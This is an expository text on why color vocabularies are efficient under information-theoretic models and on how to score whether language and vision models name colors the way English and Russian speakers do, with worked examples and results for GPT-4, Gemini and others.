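Suppose there are only four chips, in a row from green to blue, and speakers refer to each equally often. The speaker's belief assigns a probability of 0.8 to the intended chip and 0.2 to its neighbor, or 0.1 to each neighbor if the chip has two.

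Before hearing a word, the listener gives the four chips probabilities of 0.225, 0.275, 0.275 and 0.225, an uncertainty of 1.99 bits. If one word covers chips 1 and 2 and another covers chips 3 and 4, a listener who hears the first word averages the beliefs for chips 1 and 2, which gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 and 0. Hearing the word therefore reduces the listener's uncertainty by 0.76 bits, to 1.23 bits.

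If the first word covers chips 1 and 3 instead, the average is 0.40, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.05. This leaves 1.68 bits of uncertainty, so the word supplies only 0.31 bits. The complexity is 1 bit in both cases, but the second system wastes more of it by giving the same name to colors that people wouldn't confuse. The table adds some other systems:

| Chips that share a word | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
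|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 0 | 0 |
| {1} and {2,3,4} | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 1 | 0.31 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 1 | 0.76 |
| {1,2}, {3} and {4} | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} and {4} | 2 | 1.17 |

Even with a word for every chip, accuracy reaches only 1.17 bits because the speaker's own belief is blurred. Going from the best two-word system to four words adds a full bit of complexity and 0.41 bits of accuracy.

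Whether that is worthwhile depends on β. Among the systems in the table, a single word gives the lowest F when β is below about 1.32. Two words, one for {1,2} and one for {3,4}, give the lowest F when β is between about 1.32 and 2.42, and four words do when β is higher.

All of these systems have sharp boundaries, but a soft boundary can be better. Suppose that speakers always use the first word for chip 1 and the second for chip 4, but use the "wrong" word 10% of the time for each of the middle chips. Complexity falls to 0.77 bits and accuracy to 0.62. This system is both less complex and more accurate than the sharp system with {1} and {2,3,4}. It also has a lower F than {1,2} and {3,4} if β is below about 1.68. So when people waver near a boundary, they may not be making mistakes, because precision there adds complexity but gives the listener relatively little information.

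### Results for human languages

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the model to the 110 WCS languages and to American English, using the English names that Lindsey and Brown collected. They estimated communicative need from four fifths of the languages and tested the model on the rest, then repeated this until they had tested every language. The average efficiency loss was 0.18. This is small compared with the range of complexity among the WCS languages, which Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) give as 0.84 to 2.65 bits in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*. Six equally common words with sharp boundaries would have a complexity of about 2.65 bits.

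The model's optimal systems also resemble real ones. For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the actual naming distribution with the optimal one at the corresponding β, using a version of the Normalized Information Distance (NID) that allows for soft boundaries. A distance of 0 means that two systems sort the chips identically. The average distance was 0.18. They also tested an earlier model, which measures complexity by counting the commonly used color terms. Its average loss was 0.70 and its average distance was 0.47. For a more even comparison with the earlier model, they also compared each language with the best IB system of equal complexity. The loss stayed at 0.18 and the distance rose only to 0.21.

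In this model, most of the variation between languages comes from a single number, β. At a low β, the best system has only a few categories. As β rises, its boundaries shift gradually, and at certain values a new category appears. *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), a summary of the work, compares the appearance of new categories to Berlin and Kay's sequence, in which languages add basic color terms in a partly fixed order. The boundary shifts between these points resemble rival accounts in which color vocabularies grow gradually.

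The same summary also mentions that the best IB systems, like human color naming systems, have soft boundaries and often leave large regions of color space without a consistent name. The well-formedness score can't reproduce either feature because it gives every chip exactly one name.

Carlsson and colleagues note that the model's best three-term systems differ somewhat from those of real three-term languages. The well-formedness score has a similar problem. In *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, the search for the best three categories often ended with black, white and yellow-green, which scored only slightly lower than black, white and red. With so few words, quite different systems may be almost equally good.

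### Communicative need

In the four-chip example, speakers refer to every chip equally often. If they referred to some chips more than others, a different boundary may be more informative. Suppose that 90% of references are to chips 1 and 2, divided equally. A boundary in the middle of the row then gives only 0.33 bits of accuracy, because the listener could already guess which side of it the color is on. A boundary between chips 1 and 2 gives 0.46 bits, but it also has about twice the complexity. People who often need to tell two greens apart might therefore have good reason to put a boundary between them.

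Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, argued that need of this kind explains much of what languages have in common. They measured how precisely a language communicates each color with a quantity called expected surprisal:

S(c) = −Σ p(w|c) log₂ p(c|w)

A color's surprisal is low if the names people give it let a listener pick it out easily. In a set of 80 equally likely chips, for example, a word that everyone uses for the same 4 chips leaves a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word for 32 chips leaves 5 bits. In all 110 languages of the World Color Survey, surprisal was lower for warm colors (reds and yellows) than for cool ones (greens and blues). Gibson and colleagues also analyzed a large collection of photographs in which people had identified the salient objects, and found that the objects tended to have warm colors and the backgrounds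 cool ones. Since people talk about objects more than backgrounds, they may need words for warm colors more often.

Needs may also differ between cultures. Gibson and colleagues found that the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of Bolivia, communicated colors less efficiently and were less likely to mention color when describing familiar objects. The Tsimane' used color words more for artificially colored objects than for natural ones, and Gibson and colleagues suggest that industrialization makes color more useful. A color word is most useful for telling apart things that are otherwise alike, such as two plastic cups.

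Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, replied that the pattern of warm and cool colors doesn't by itself show the influence of need. For each language, they grouped the same 80 chips into clusters of nearby colors in CIELAB, using as many clusters as the language had terms and no information about need or actual names. These artificial systems also communicated warm colors more precisely than cool ones. When they weighted colors based on how often each appeared in objects instead of backgrounds, each chip's average surprisal in the artificial systems correlated at 0.73 with its average in the real languages.

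With equal weights, the correlation was significant only without the lightest and darkest rows of chips. The real languages were good at communicating light colors and the artificial ones were not, so the shape of color space doesn't explain everything. But the shape of color space may also help explain the photographs. The colors most typical of objects tended to be those farthest from gray, so objects may often have warm colors because those colors attract attention.

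The reply then gave a different argument that need does matter. For any set of color words, one can calculate how often speakers would have to refer to each color for the words to convey as much information as possible. At that ideal, need and surprisal have an exact relationship:

−log p(c) = S(c) + constant

Speakers should communicate most precisely about the colors they refer to most. Zaslavsky and colleagues tested this on the real naming data using different estimates of need, or how often speakers refer to each color. An estimate from the artificial systems, which reflects only the shape of color space, fit poorly, with a correlation of 0.32. The estimate from the photographs fit much better, at 0.83, even though Gibson and colleagues had derived it without color names. Zaslavsky and colleagues concluded that both perception and need influence color naming.

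The photographs are good evidence because they are independent of the words. But when Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated need from the naming data instead, warm colors were no longer communicated more precisely, and the two most needed colors were a light one and a dark one. Whether warm colors are better communicated therefore depends on which estimate of need we accept.

Twomey, Roberts and colleagues also inferred needs from color words, for 130 languages, and estimated that speakers need to refer to some regions of color space up to 30 times as often as to others. They did not count how often people talk about each color. When a language had precise words for red, they inferred that its speakers often need to talk about red.

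### How much depends on the assumptions

The need distribution in the main IB results is also inferred. For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the need distribution that would make its words most informative, then averaged these distributions across languages. This is somewhat circular, because the needs used to test whether words suit people's needs are themselves inferred from words. Testing on languages left out of the average and using a single distribution for all languages reduce the problem but don't remove it. A tendency that most languages share for some other reason would still appear in the average and be counted as a need.

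Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld examined how much the assumed need affects what the theory explains. They studied convexity, the tendency of a color category to include all the colors between its members. In the color data, they measured each system's convexity, on a scale that allows for soft boundaries, and its closeness to the best possible systems. They included real languages, the best IB systems, and versions of both with the names of some chips shuffled. Convexity correlated only modestly with closeness to the best systems (0.30) but strongly with accuracy (0.90).

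They then built small artificial worlds in which they could change one assumption at a time. In a row of 11 meanings that speakers needed equally often, convexity and efficiency correlated at 0.93. When they put 91% of the need on the two ends of the row, the correlation fell to 0.29, close to the figure for color. In another world with both this lopsided need and duplicate meanings, the correlation was −0.95, so more efficient systems tended to be less convex. Whether efficient communication favors convex categories therefore depends heavily on what people need to talk about. The standard color model also has a fairly uneven need distribution, which may be why efficiency only partly explains convexity there.

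The blur in the speaker's belief is just as important, because it is the model's only source of information about which colors are similar. If the speaker in the four-chip example were always certain of the chip, accuracy would equal complexity for every possible system, and the absurd pairing {1,3} and {2,4} would be as efficient as {1,2} and {3,4}. The blur is based on CIELAB, which only approximates how people see color differences.

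The amount of blur also affects how many words are worthwhile. If the speaker's belief put a probability of 0.6 on the right chip instead of 0.8, going from the two-word system {1,2} and {3,4} to four words would gain 0.19 bits instead of 0.41. Zaslavsky and colleagues took the blur from research on how well people distinguish colors, rather than adjusting it to fit the color names. A person or machine that distinguished colors differently would have a different set of efficient systems.

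### Systems that are equally efficient but different

Even with need and blur fixed, more than one set of boundaries can be optimal under the theory. In the four-chip example, two three-word systems with sharp boundaries tie for best. One gives chips 1 and 2 the same name, and the other gives chips 3 and 4 the same name. Each has a complexity of 1.5 bits and an accuracy of 0.96 bits. A population that uses the first system and a model that uses the second would have identical scores, yet the population would have one word for the two greens and separate words for the two blues, while the model would do the opposite.

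Carlsson and colleagues found that this also happens with the real chips. They made 800 artificial naming systems with between three and ten categories each, by choosing random chips as the centers of the categories and making each name less likely with distance from its center:

q(w|c) ∝ exp(−η × dist(c, center of w)²)

They also chose at random the value of η, which sets how sharp the boundaries are. They kept only systems whose complexity was within the range of the WCS languages. All of these systems came close to the theoretical limit, and most tended to be more efficient than the human languages. But 38% of the systems were unlike any WCS language, with a distance of at least 0.29 from the closest one. These were also more efficient than the human languages, and if anything slightly more efficient than the artificial systems that resembled one.

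Human languages are close to the limit, and the best systems the IB model finds resemble them, so efficiency probably helps explain their boundaries. However, almost any set of compact, bell-shaped categories in CIELAB also seems to come close to the limit, so being near it is weak evidence that a system resembles a human one. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), networks that learned to name colors by playing a communication game became about as efficient as human languages, but Carlsson and colleagues point out that the networks' categories did not always resemble human ones.

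Efficiency still rules out many possible naming systems. A system that gave one name to a scattered set of unrelated colors would be far from the limit, and an AI model that named colors this way would differ from every population in the WCS. But English, which has separate words for green and blue, and many languages with one word for both can all be close to the limit. They differ in complexity, and the theory doesn't specify how much complexity a community should accept. An English-speaking customer who asks for green curtains needs a model that draws the boundary where English speakers do. A low efficiency loss can't show that a model does this, so researchers have to compare its names with English speakers' names for each chip.

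## How to score the match between a model and a population

To compare a model's color names with those of English speakers, a researcher has to choose a set of colors, present them to the model, record the names it gives, and calculate how closely they match the speakers' names. The researcher also needs a baseline for the score, because two groups of English speakers don't agree perfectly either. Each of these choices can change the score even if the model stays the same.

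### Choosing and presenting the colors

Most researchers use the 330 chips because the human answers already exist. A smaller set can make a model look better. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* first compared the color names its models gave with human data on 111 highly saturated chips, where people agree most. It then used all 330 chips, with two computer models of human color naming as the reference. Molmo 7B, for example, scored 98% in the first comparison and 82% or 83% in the second. Some of this drop may come from the change of reference, since a computer model of human naming doesn't perfectly match what people say.

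The score also depends on the format of the input. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, gave language models each chip as three sRGB numbers, and also showed plain colored squares to the models that accept images. When they gave four of the best models CIELAB coordinates instead, agreement with English fell and the categories became much noisier. CIELAB tracks human color vision better than sRGB does, but the models have probably seen far fewer CIELAB coordinates, because web pages are full of sRGB codes. A score based on color codes therefore partly measures how familiar a model is with the code.

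The score can also depend on how the chips are drawn. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, drew each chip both as a flat patch and as a shaded sphere, which looks more like the photographs that image models learn from. For one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the correlation with a reference based on human color naming was 0.40 with patches and 0.56 with spheres.

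### Collecting the names

Researchers can let a model name colors freely or have it choose from a list. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* asked "What would you call this color?" 100 times for each color, with a different random seed each time, and took the most common answer as the model's name. Imel and Zaslavsky allowed only the 14 names that were most common for at least some chips in Lindsey and Brown's English data. They presented the chips one at a time in random order, and the models could not see their earlier answers. For models with public weights, they calculated the probability of each of the 14 names as a continuation of the prompt, which avoids interpreting a written answer.

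A hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people. The model's answers vary because the software picks each word at random, using probabilities the model supplies, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At the lowest temperature, a model would give nearly the same answer every time, even for a chip where "green" is only slightly more probable than "blue". Models also differ in consistency at their default settings. Qwen2.5 had only two names that it gave to at least one color in all 100 responses, while GLM4.1V had 24. A model's most common names are therefore easier to compare with people's than the spread of its answers is.

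### Three scores for naming agreement

The simplest score is the share of chips for which the population and the model have the same most common name:

name match = (chips with the same most common name) / N

Here N is the number of chips. Suppose six chips run from clear green to clear blue. English speakers call the first three green and the last three blue, or GGGBBB for short. A model labels them GGBBBB. The two differ only on the third chip, so the name match is 5/6, or 83%.

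The Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) looks at pairs of chips instead. Two chips either share a name or they don't, and the ARI measures how well the population and the model agree about this, after allowing for chance. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of chips that the population puts in category i and the model puts in category j. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the total sizes of those categories, and let pairs(n) = n(n − 1)/2. Then

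S = Σ pairs(nᵢⱼ), A = Σ pairs(aᵢ), B = Σ pairs(bⱼ), E = A × B / pairs(N)

ARI = (S − E) / [(A + B)/2 − E]

S is the number of pairs of chips that share a name in both systems. E is the average value S would have if someone shuffled the names among the chips while keeping each category the same size. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) credits this correction to a 1985 paper by Hubert and Arabie.

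Our six chips form 15 pairs. English gives a shared name to 6 of them and the model to 7, and 4 pairs share a name in both. We would expect 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs to do so by chance. The ARI is therefore (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32.

The third score comes from the Normalized Information Distance (NID) and measures how much the model's names tell us about the population's:

1 − NID = I(P;Q) / max[H(P), H(Q)]

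P is the population's name for a randomly chosen chip and Q is the model's. H(P) is the uncertainty about P in bits, and I(P;Q) is the number of bits by which knowing one name reduces the uncertainty about the other:

H(P) = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

I(P;Q) = Σ p(i,j) log₂ [p(i,j) / (p(i) p(j))]

English divides the six chips equally, so H(P) is 1 bit. The model divides them into two and four, so H(Q) is 0.92 bits. If the model labels a chip "green", English speakers do too. If it labels a chip "blue", there is a 3 in 4 chance that English speakers do too, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The model labels two thirds of the chips "blue", so the average uncertainty is 0.54 bits. The model's labels therefore reduce the uncertainty by 0.46 bits, and 1 − NID is 0.46.

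A disagreement about one chip thus gives scores of 83%, 0.32 and 0.46. The table shows how some other models would score against English speakers who answer GGGBBB. T stands for "teal".

| Model's names for the six chips | Name match | ARI | 1 − NID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGBBBB | 83% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| BGGBBB | 83% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| GGTTBB | 67% | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| lime, green, teal, cyan, azure, blue | 33% | 0 | 0.39 |
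| BBBBBB | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| BBBGGG | 0% | 1 | 1 |

A model that calls every chip blue matches half of the names but scores 0 on 1 − NID, because an answer that never changes gives no information about what English speakers would say. It also scores 0 on the ARI. But a model could get a fairly high name match just by overusing the name of a large category.

The ARI and 1 − NID depend only on how the chips are grouped, not on the words used, so they are suitable for comparing a model's English names with those of a language that shares no words with English. But the last model in the table calls every green chip "blue" and every blue chip "green", and still gets a perfect score on both measures. Researchers who compare a model with speakers of the same language should therefore also report the name match.

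The score 1 − NID also has no correction for chance. The model with six different names gets 0.39, although any set of six different names would have scored the same, in any order. On the 330 chips, two unrelated systems with 14 equally large categories would score about 0.1 instead of 0. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* gives a corrected version, which subtracts the mutual information expected by chance:

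AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max I − E[I])

With max[H(P), H(Q)] as the maximum, our original model scores 0.34 and the model with six different names scores 0. The uncorrected score is still common. According to *Modelling-based experiment retrieval* (2015), a systematic comparison in 2010 found that NID was the best general-purpose distance of its kind.

The ARI gives large categories a lot of weight because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a category's size. A category with 60 chips contains 1,770 pairs, while one with 10 chips contains 45. A model could misplace every chip in a small category, such as orange or pink, with little effect on its ARI.

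None of the three scores reflects how similar the colors are. The first two models in the table get identical scores, though one puts the boundary a single chip too early, as some English speakers might, and the other calls the clearest green in the row "blue". Nor do the scores reflect how strongly people agree, which mode maps also leave out. The version of NID for soft boundaries includes the strength of agreement but still counts all the chips as equally different from one another.

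### How well people agree with one another

The two groups of English speakers in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* agreed with each other at only 0.73 when using a fixed list of names. A model that scored 0.65 against one of these groups on the same scale would be at almost 90% of the human level, but it would seem much worse compared with a perfect score of 1.

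If there is only one group of speakers, a researcher can estimate the ceiling by splitting the group into random halves and comparing them. With the World Color Survey (WCS), this leaves about 12 speakers per language in each half, so the halves will differ partly by chance and the estimate will be too low. The ceiling and the model's score also have to be based on the same chips and the same measure. A ceiling calculated from focal colors alone, for example, would be too high for the full grid.

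A model can match individual speakers more often than they match each other if it always gives the majority answer. Suppose that 13 of 24 speakers call a chip green and 11 call it blue. Two different speakers, chosen at random, give the same name 48% of the time, but a model that always outputs "green" matches a random speaker 54% of the time. A score above the human level therefore doesn't show that a model understands color words better than people do, since its answers may only vary less than the population's.

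### Measures of internal similarity

Measures of representational alignment start from two tables of how different each pair of colors is, one for people and one for the model. The human table usually comes from ratings. The model's table can come from ratings it gives when prompted or from the distances between its internal states. Prompted ratings are behavior, and a model could give human-like ratings without having human-like internal states.

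**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** calculates the correlation between the two tables. Most of the color studies use Spearman's correlation, which compares only how the pairs rank from most to least similar. It therefore can't detect stretching, so the correlation would be 1 even if every difference in the model's table were the square of the matching difference in the human table.

A high correlation can also reflect broad categories and little else. Suppose that people place three greens at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line and three blues at 11, 12 and 13. A model places the same greens at 3, 1 and 2 and the same blues at 13, 11 and 12, so every chip is in the wrong place. The Pearson correlation between the two tables of pairwise distances is 0.93, because the large gap between greens and blues dominates it, while Spearman's correlation is 0.62.

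RSA can also make the opposite mistake. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe two systems that carry the same two signals, but one devotes 99% of its neurons to the first signal and the other devotes 99% to the second. If the signals were hue and lightness, both systems would contain the same information about color, but RSA would rate them as very dissimilar. A regression that predicts one system from the other would treat them as identical. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend using several measures where possible.

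**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares tables of similarities instead of differences. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, convert each distance d to a similarity of exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance in the table. They then center the table, so that each row and column averages zero. If K and L are the centered tables for the model and the reference, the score is

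CKA = Σ K(i,j) L(i,j) / √[Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)²]

Rotating or uniformly enlarging the model's whole arrangement of colors doesn't change its CKA score. This is usually an advantage, because the directions and scale of a model's internal space have no meaning in themselves. But CKA reduces the whole comparison to one number, so it can't show which colors are out of place. Loyola and colleagues use CIELAB distances as their reference, so their score measures agreement with a standard approximation of human perception rather than with people's judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that different ways of estimating CKA can give very different scores, so comparing values from different papers is risky.

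**Partial correlation** addresses a different problem. A model might agree with people's color categories only because both follow the physical layout of color space. Igali and Shamoi remove the part of the agreement that CIELAB distances can account for:

partial correlation = (r_MH − r_MC × r_HC) / √[(1 − r_MC²)(1 − r_HC²)]

Here r_MH is the correlation between the model and the human reference, and r_MC and r_HC are their respective correlations with CIELAB distances. If r_MH is 0.6 and the other two are 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.22. Igali and Shamoi found that the image model OpenCLIP had a correlation of 0.44 with the human reference but a partial correlation of about −0.03, so CIELAB distances could account for all of its agreement with the reference.

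The formula removes only what CIELAB captures, so a model could get a positive result by representing perceived color differences better than CIELAB does, even if it hasn't learned human categories. A low result isn't necessarily bad, because human categories depend partly on how similar colors look, and removing those similarities also removes part of what a model should get right.

**Gromov-Wasserstein matching** is a stricter test because it is not told which color in one table corresponds to which color in the other. It has to work this out from the pattern of differences alone, much as one might match two unlabeled maps of the same cities. It searches for the set of matching weights Γ that minimizes

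GWD = Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is the difference between colors i and j for people, and D′_kl is the difference between colors k and l for the model. Γ_ik is the weight on matching the human color i with the model's color k. The sum is small if pairs of colors that are far apart for people match pairs that are far apart for the model. Afterwards, the researcher uses the labels to count how many colors the method matched with themselves. In the example with scrambled greens and blues, the method would find a perfect fit but match every chip with a different one, so the matching rate would be 0%.

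*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) shows how much the choice of score can matter with real data. It used similarity ratings of 93 colors from 426 people with typical color vision. The correlation with these ratings was 0.71 for CIELAB distances and 0.77 for GPT-4's ratings. But the matching rate was 4.3% for CIELAB and 91.4% for GPT-4, where chance would give about 1%. People with red-green color blindness had a correlation of 0.57 with the typical group and a matching rate of 7.5%.

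A low matching rate can exaggerate a difference, because matching a color with its nearest neighbor counts as a complete miss. Symmetry can also cause wrong matches. If six chips were evenly spaced on a line from green to blue, the reverse order would fit equally well, and clear green might be matched with clear blue. The search can also miss the best solution, so the 2023 paper ran it 500 times with different settings and starting points and kept the result with the lowest GWD.

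These measures also need a human standard. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, found that the method could correctly match groups of people with typical color vision to each other, so the method alone can't explain a model's failure on the same colors. But group averages leave out differences between individuals. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, collected similarity judgments for 58 colors and found that the resulting arrangements vary between people in structured ways.

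### The cost of a mismatch to a listener

A shopper who asks for green curtains is less interested in a model's ARI than in whether it finds the right curtains. We can measure this as the chance that a listener picks the color the speaker meant:

P(correct) = (1/N) Σ q(w|c) ℓ(c|w)

The sum is over all chips c and words w, where q(w|c) is the probability that the speaker uses w for c, and ℓ(c|w) is the probability that the listener picks c after hearing w.

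Suppose the listener picks at random among the chips they would call by the word they hear. If two English speakers with the system GGGBBB name our six chips to each other, the listener is right a third of the time. If the model GGBBBB is the speaker, this falls to 28%, because it calls the third chip blue and the English listener never picks that chip on hearing "blue". If the English speaker names the chips and the model listens, the figure is 29%. If the model calls every chip blue, the English listener is right 17% of the time, the same as guessing among all six.

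The model BGGBBB also gives the listener a 28% chance of picking the right chip, but its errors are larger. When it labels the first chip blue, the listener's pick is four steps away on average, compared with two steps when GGBBBB labels the third chip blue. Over all six chips, the listener's average error is 0.89 steps when another English speaker names the chips, 1.06 when GGBBBB does and 1.39 when BGGBBB does. The average error therefore separates two models that the naming scores could not. With real chips, researchers could use CIELAB distances instead of steps.

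### The Color Communication Game

Real listeners don't pick at random from a category, and Angela Brown and Delwin Lindsey tested what they do instead in *The color communication game*. A sender named each of 30 color samples with a single term, and a receiver saw or heard each term and picked the sample they thought the sender had named. The game was played by 70 English-speaking and 63 Somali-speaking pairs, though the English-speaking pairs came from only 31 people, who each played with everyone in a small group. People also played receiver for their own terms.

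Brown and Lindsey first calculated how well the pairs should communicate based on their color names alone. Their measure was the mutual information between the sender's sample and the receiver's choice, which has the same formula as I(P;Q) above. They assumed that receivers who also use the sender's term pick at random among the samples they gave that name, and that receivers who don't use it pick at random among all 30. If both people use the same w terms in the same way, and each term covers the same number of samples, the mutual information reaches its maximum of log₂ w bits.

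In both languages, the pairs fell about 1.7 bits short of the maximum for the receiver's vocabulary. English speakers used an average of about 21 terms, which could carry up to 4.4 bits, so English pairs conveyed about 2.7 bits. Six or seven terms would carry that much if both people used them identically. The pairs lost information because senders often used terms that the receivers hadn't used, or used the same terms for different samples than the receivers did.

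The English speakers then played a second round, knowing that someone would have to identify the colors from their words. They used more terms, about 26 on average. This raised the mutual information by 0.40 bits when they played with their own terms but by only 0.13 bits between people, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. Extra words help little if other people use them differently, so a model with a large color vocabulary won't necessarily communicate better.

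However, the receivers did better than their own color names predicted. Somali-speaking pairs picked the exact sample 1.9 times as often as in a simulation based on those names. This seems to be mainly because people understand more terms than they use. English-speaking senders used 19 different terms for a group of samples around teal, and receivers still chose appropriate samples. A naming score would count many of these terms as disagreements. It would also count a model's "turquoise" as a disagreement where most people say "teal", although a human listener would probably understand the word.

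Receivers also tended to pick typical examples. A receiver who heard "blue" might choose a typical blue over a dark one, perhaps because a sender who meant the dark one would have said "navy". An estimate of how much a model's color names would reduce listeners' accuracy should therefore not assume that listeners choose at random within a category.

When people played with their own terms, English speakers picked a sample they had earlier given the name in question about 27 times out of 30, and Somali speakers about 23 times. With someone else's terms, the figures were about 15 and 11. Some of the errors people made with their own terms may come from poor memory, but their category boundaries may also shift slightly from moment to moment. A reasonable standard for a model is therefore to communicate with English speakers about as well as another English speaker does. Testing this requires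 having people play the game with the model.

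## How large language models name colors in English and Russian

A text-only language model can name a color if it receives the color as a code. On a web page, our blue-green chip 7.5BG 6/8 would have the hex code #00A7A7, which gives the three sRGB values as pairs of base-16 digits. In 2023, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by giving them such codes and asking for color names in English and Russian. The researchers chose Russian because its speakers divide what English speakers call blue and purple more finely.

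### GPT models in two languages

The researchers first asked GPT-4 to name 15 basic colors. They then gave the models the code for one chip at a time and asked which of the 15 names described it best. They asked about each of the 330 chips ten times, shuffling the list every time, and took the most common answer. They translated both prompts for Russian, so GPT-4 also supplied the Russian list. Online, 103 people from the UK and 51 Russian speakers chose from the same lists to name colored squares on their own screens.

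The table gives the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) between each model and the speakers of the prompt's language, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Model | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 (0.37–0.42) | 0.35 (0.29–0.35) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 (0.46–0.52) | 0.50 (0.45–0.52) |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 (0.56–0.63) | 0.54 (0.46–0.54) |

GPT-4 clearly scores highest in English. In Russian, its interval overlaps with that of GPT-3.5, so the improvement is less certain. GPT-4's English score is about four fifths of the human level, which was 0.73 for fixed lists. The Russian scores have no human level for comparison because the researchers had only one group of Russian speakers.

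The human data are also somewhat noisy. Of the English speakers, 42 quit before the end and 5 failed a test for color blindness. When the researchers left these people out, the remaining answers agreed with the full set at 0.92.

GPT-4 overused turquoise, giving the name to 46 chips when people gave it to only 15. The extra chips are presumably neighboring greens and blues, so someone who asked GPT-4 to pick the turquoise items from a catalog of color codes would also get many that they would call green or blue. The error probably lowered GPT-4's ARI noticeably, because the ARI weights large categories heavily. One possible reason is that the standard list of named web colors includes four kinds of turquoise, so GPT-4 may have seen the word next to many different codes.

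### Whether a Russian prompt produces Russian boundaries

Changing the language of the prompt changed how GPT-4 grouped the same codes. In Russian it separated lighter from darker blues and purples, as Russian speakers do. The table shows the number of chips for which each name was the most common answer:

| Russian name | GPT-4 | Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (dark blue) | 18 | 29 |
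| *goluboy* (light blue) | 33 | 26 |
| *fioletovyy* (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| *lilovyy* (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

The list of names forced some of this division, because it made GPT-4 choose between *siniy* and *goluboy* for every blue. The list itself came from GPT-4, though, which suggests that the model had picked up the distinction from Russian text. But GPT-4 drew the boundary in a different place, apparently among darker blues than people did. It used the two names for about as many chips as people did (51 and 55), but it called only about a third of its chips *siniy*, while people called slightly more than half of theirs *siniy*.

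This may be due to how the colors were presented rather than a fault in GPT-4's Russian. Martinovic and colleagues found that Russian speakers move this boundary depending on which other blues they have seen. The participants saw a whole series of colors, while GPT-4 received each color code on its own.

A boundary in the right place would not have proved much either, because the English speakers in Winawer and colleagues' study divided light blue from dark blue at nearly the same point as the Russian speakers. A model could get close to the Russian boundary just by treating *goluboy* as a translation of "light blue".

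The case of lilac is even weaker. When the researchers asked the Russian participants to list basic colors themselves, *lilovyy* was not among their most common answers. The test included the word because GPT-4 had listed it, so people may have made a distinction that many of them would not have made unprompted.

The ARI scores don't show whether a Russian prompt moves GPT-4's boundaries toward those of Russian speakers, because each score compares a model only with speakers of the prompt's language. A more direct test would also compare GPT-4's Russian answers with the English speakers' answers. If its Russian answers matched the Russian speakers' clearly better, and its English answers matched the English speakers' better, that would be good evidence of a shift. The evidence so far shows that GPT-4 makes some Russian distinctions when it answers in Russian, but not that it draws the boundaries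 where Russian speakers do.

### A test of 39 models in English

Imel and Zaslavsky ran a much larger test, in English only, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They tested 39 models from six families: Google's Gemini and Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 2, and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The models whose size is public have from about 0.2 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Eighteen were base models, trained only to continue text. The other 21 were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further on requests paired with suitable responses.

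The prompt asked "What color is this", followed by three numbers between 0 and 1. For our blue-green chip, these would be roughly [0, 0.65, 0.65]. The model had to choose one of 14 names: the 11 basic color terms of English plus peach, lavender and maroon. Imel and Zaslavsky compared each model's naming system with that of Lindsey and Brown's 51 American English speakers, scoring agreement as 1 − NID. They also calculated each system's complexity and accuracy under the Information Bottleneck (IB) model.

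Most models did poorly at reproducing the English color-naming system. Gemini 2.0 Flash and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B came close, though neither matched it perfectly. Many of the base models and some smaller instruction-tuned ones failed to produce coherent categories. Imel and Zaslavsky found it striking that models with billions of parameters, trained on enormous amounts of English, could not reproduce the English system.

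Many of the models' systems were also less complex than English. With 14 names, complexity can't exceed about 3.8 bits. A model can fall well below that by using a few names for almost everything, so that it might call both a teal shirt and a navy one "blue". It can also do so by using many names with little regard to the color, so that it might call either shirt "peach".

We can't compare these results directly with GPT-4's 0.59 because the two papers used different scores, lists of names, code formats and groups of speakers, and Imel and Zaslavsky did not test GPT-4. So we can't tell whether Gemini 2.0 names colors more like an English speaker than GPT-4 did.

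### Size and instruction tuning

Across the model families, larger models and instruction-tuned models generally agreed better with English and had more complex naming systems. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which was instruction-tuned and the largest model of known size. Imel and Zaslavsky cite it as an example of a model with neither high efficiency nor close agreement with English. But the general level was so low that it was still among the four best performers they chose for further experiments.

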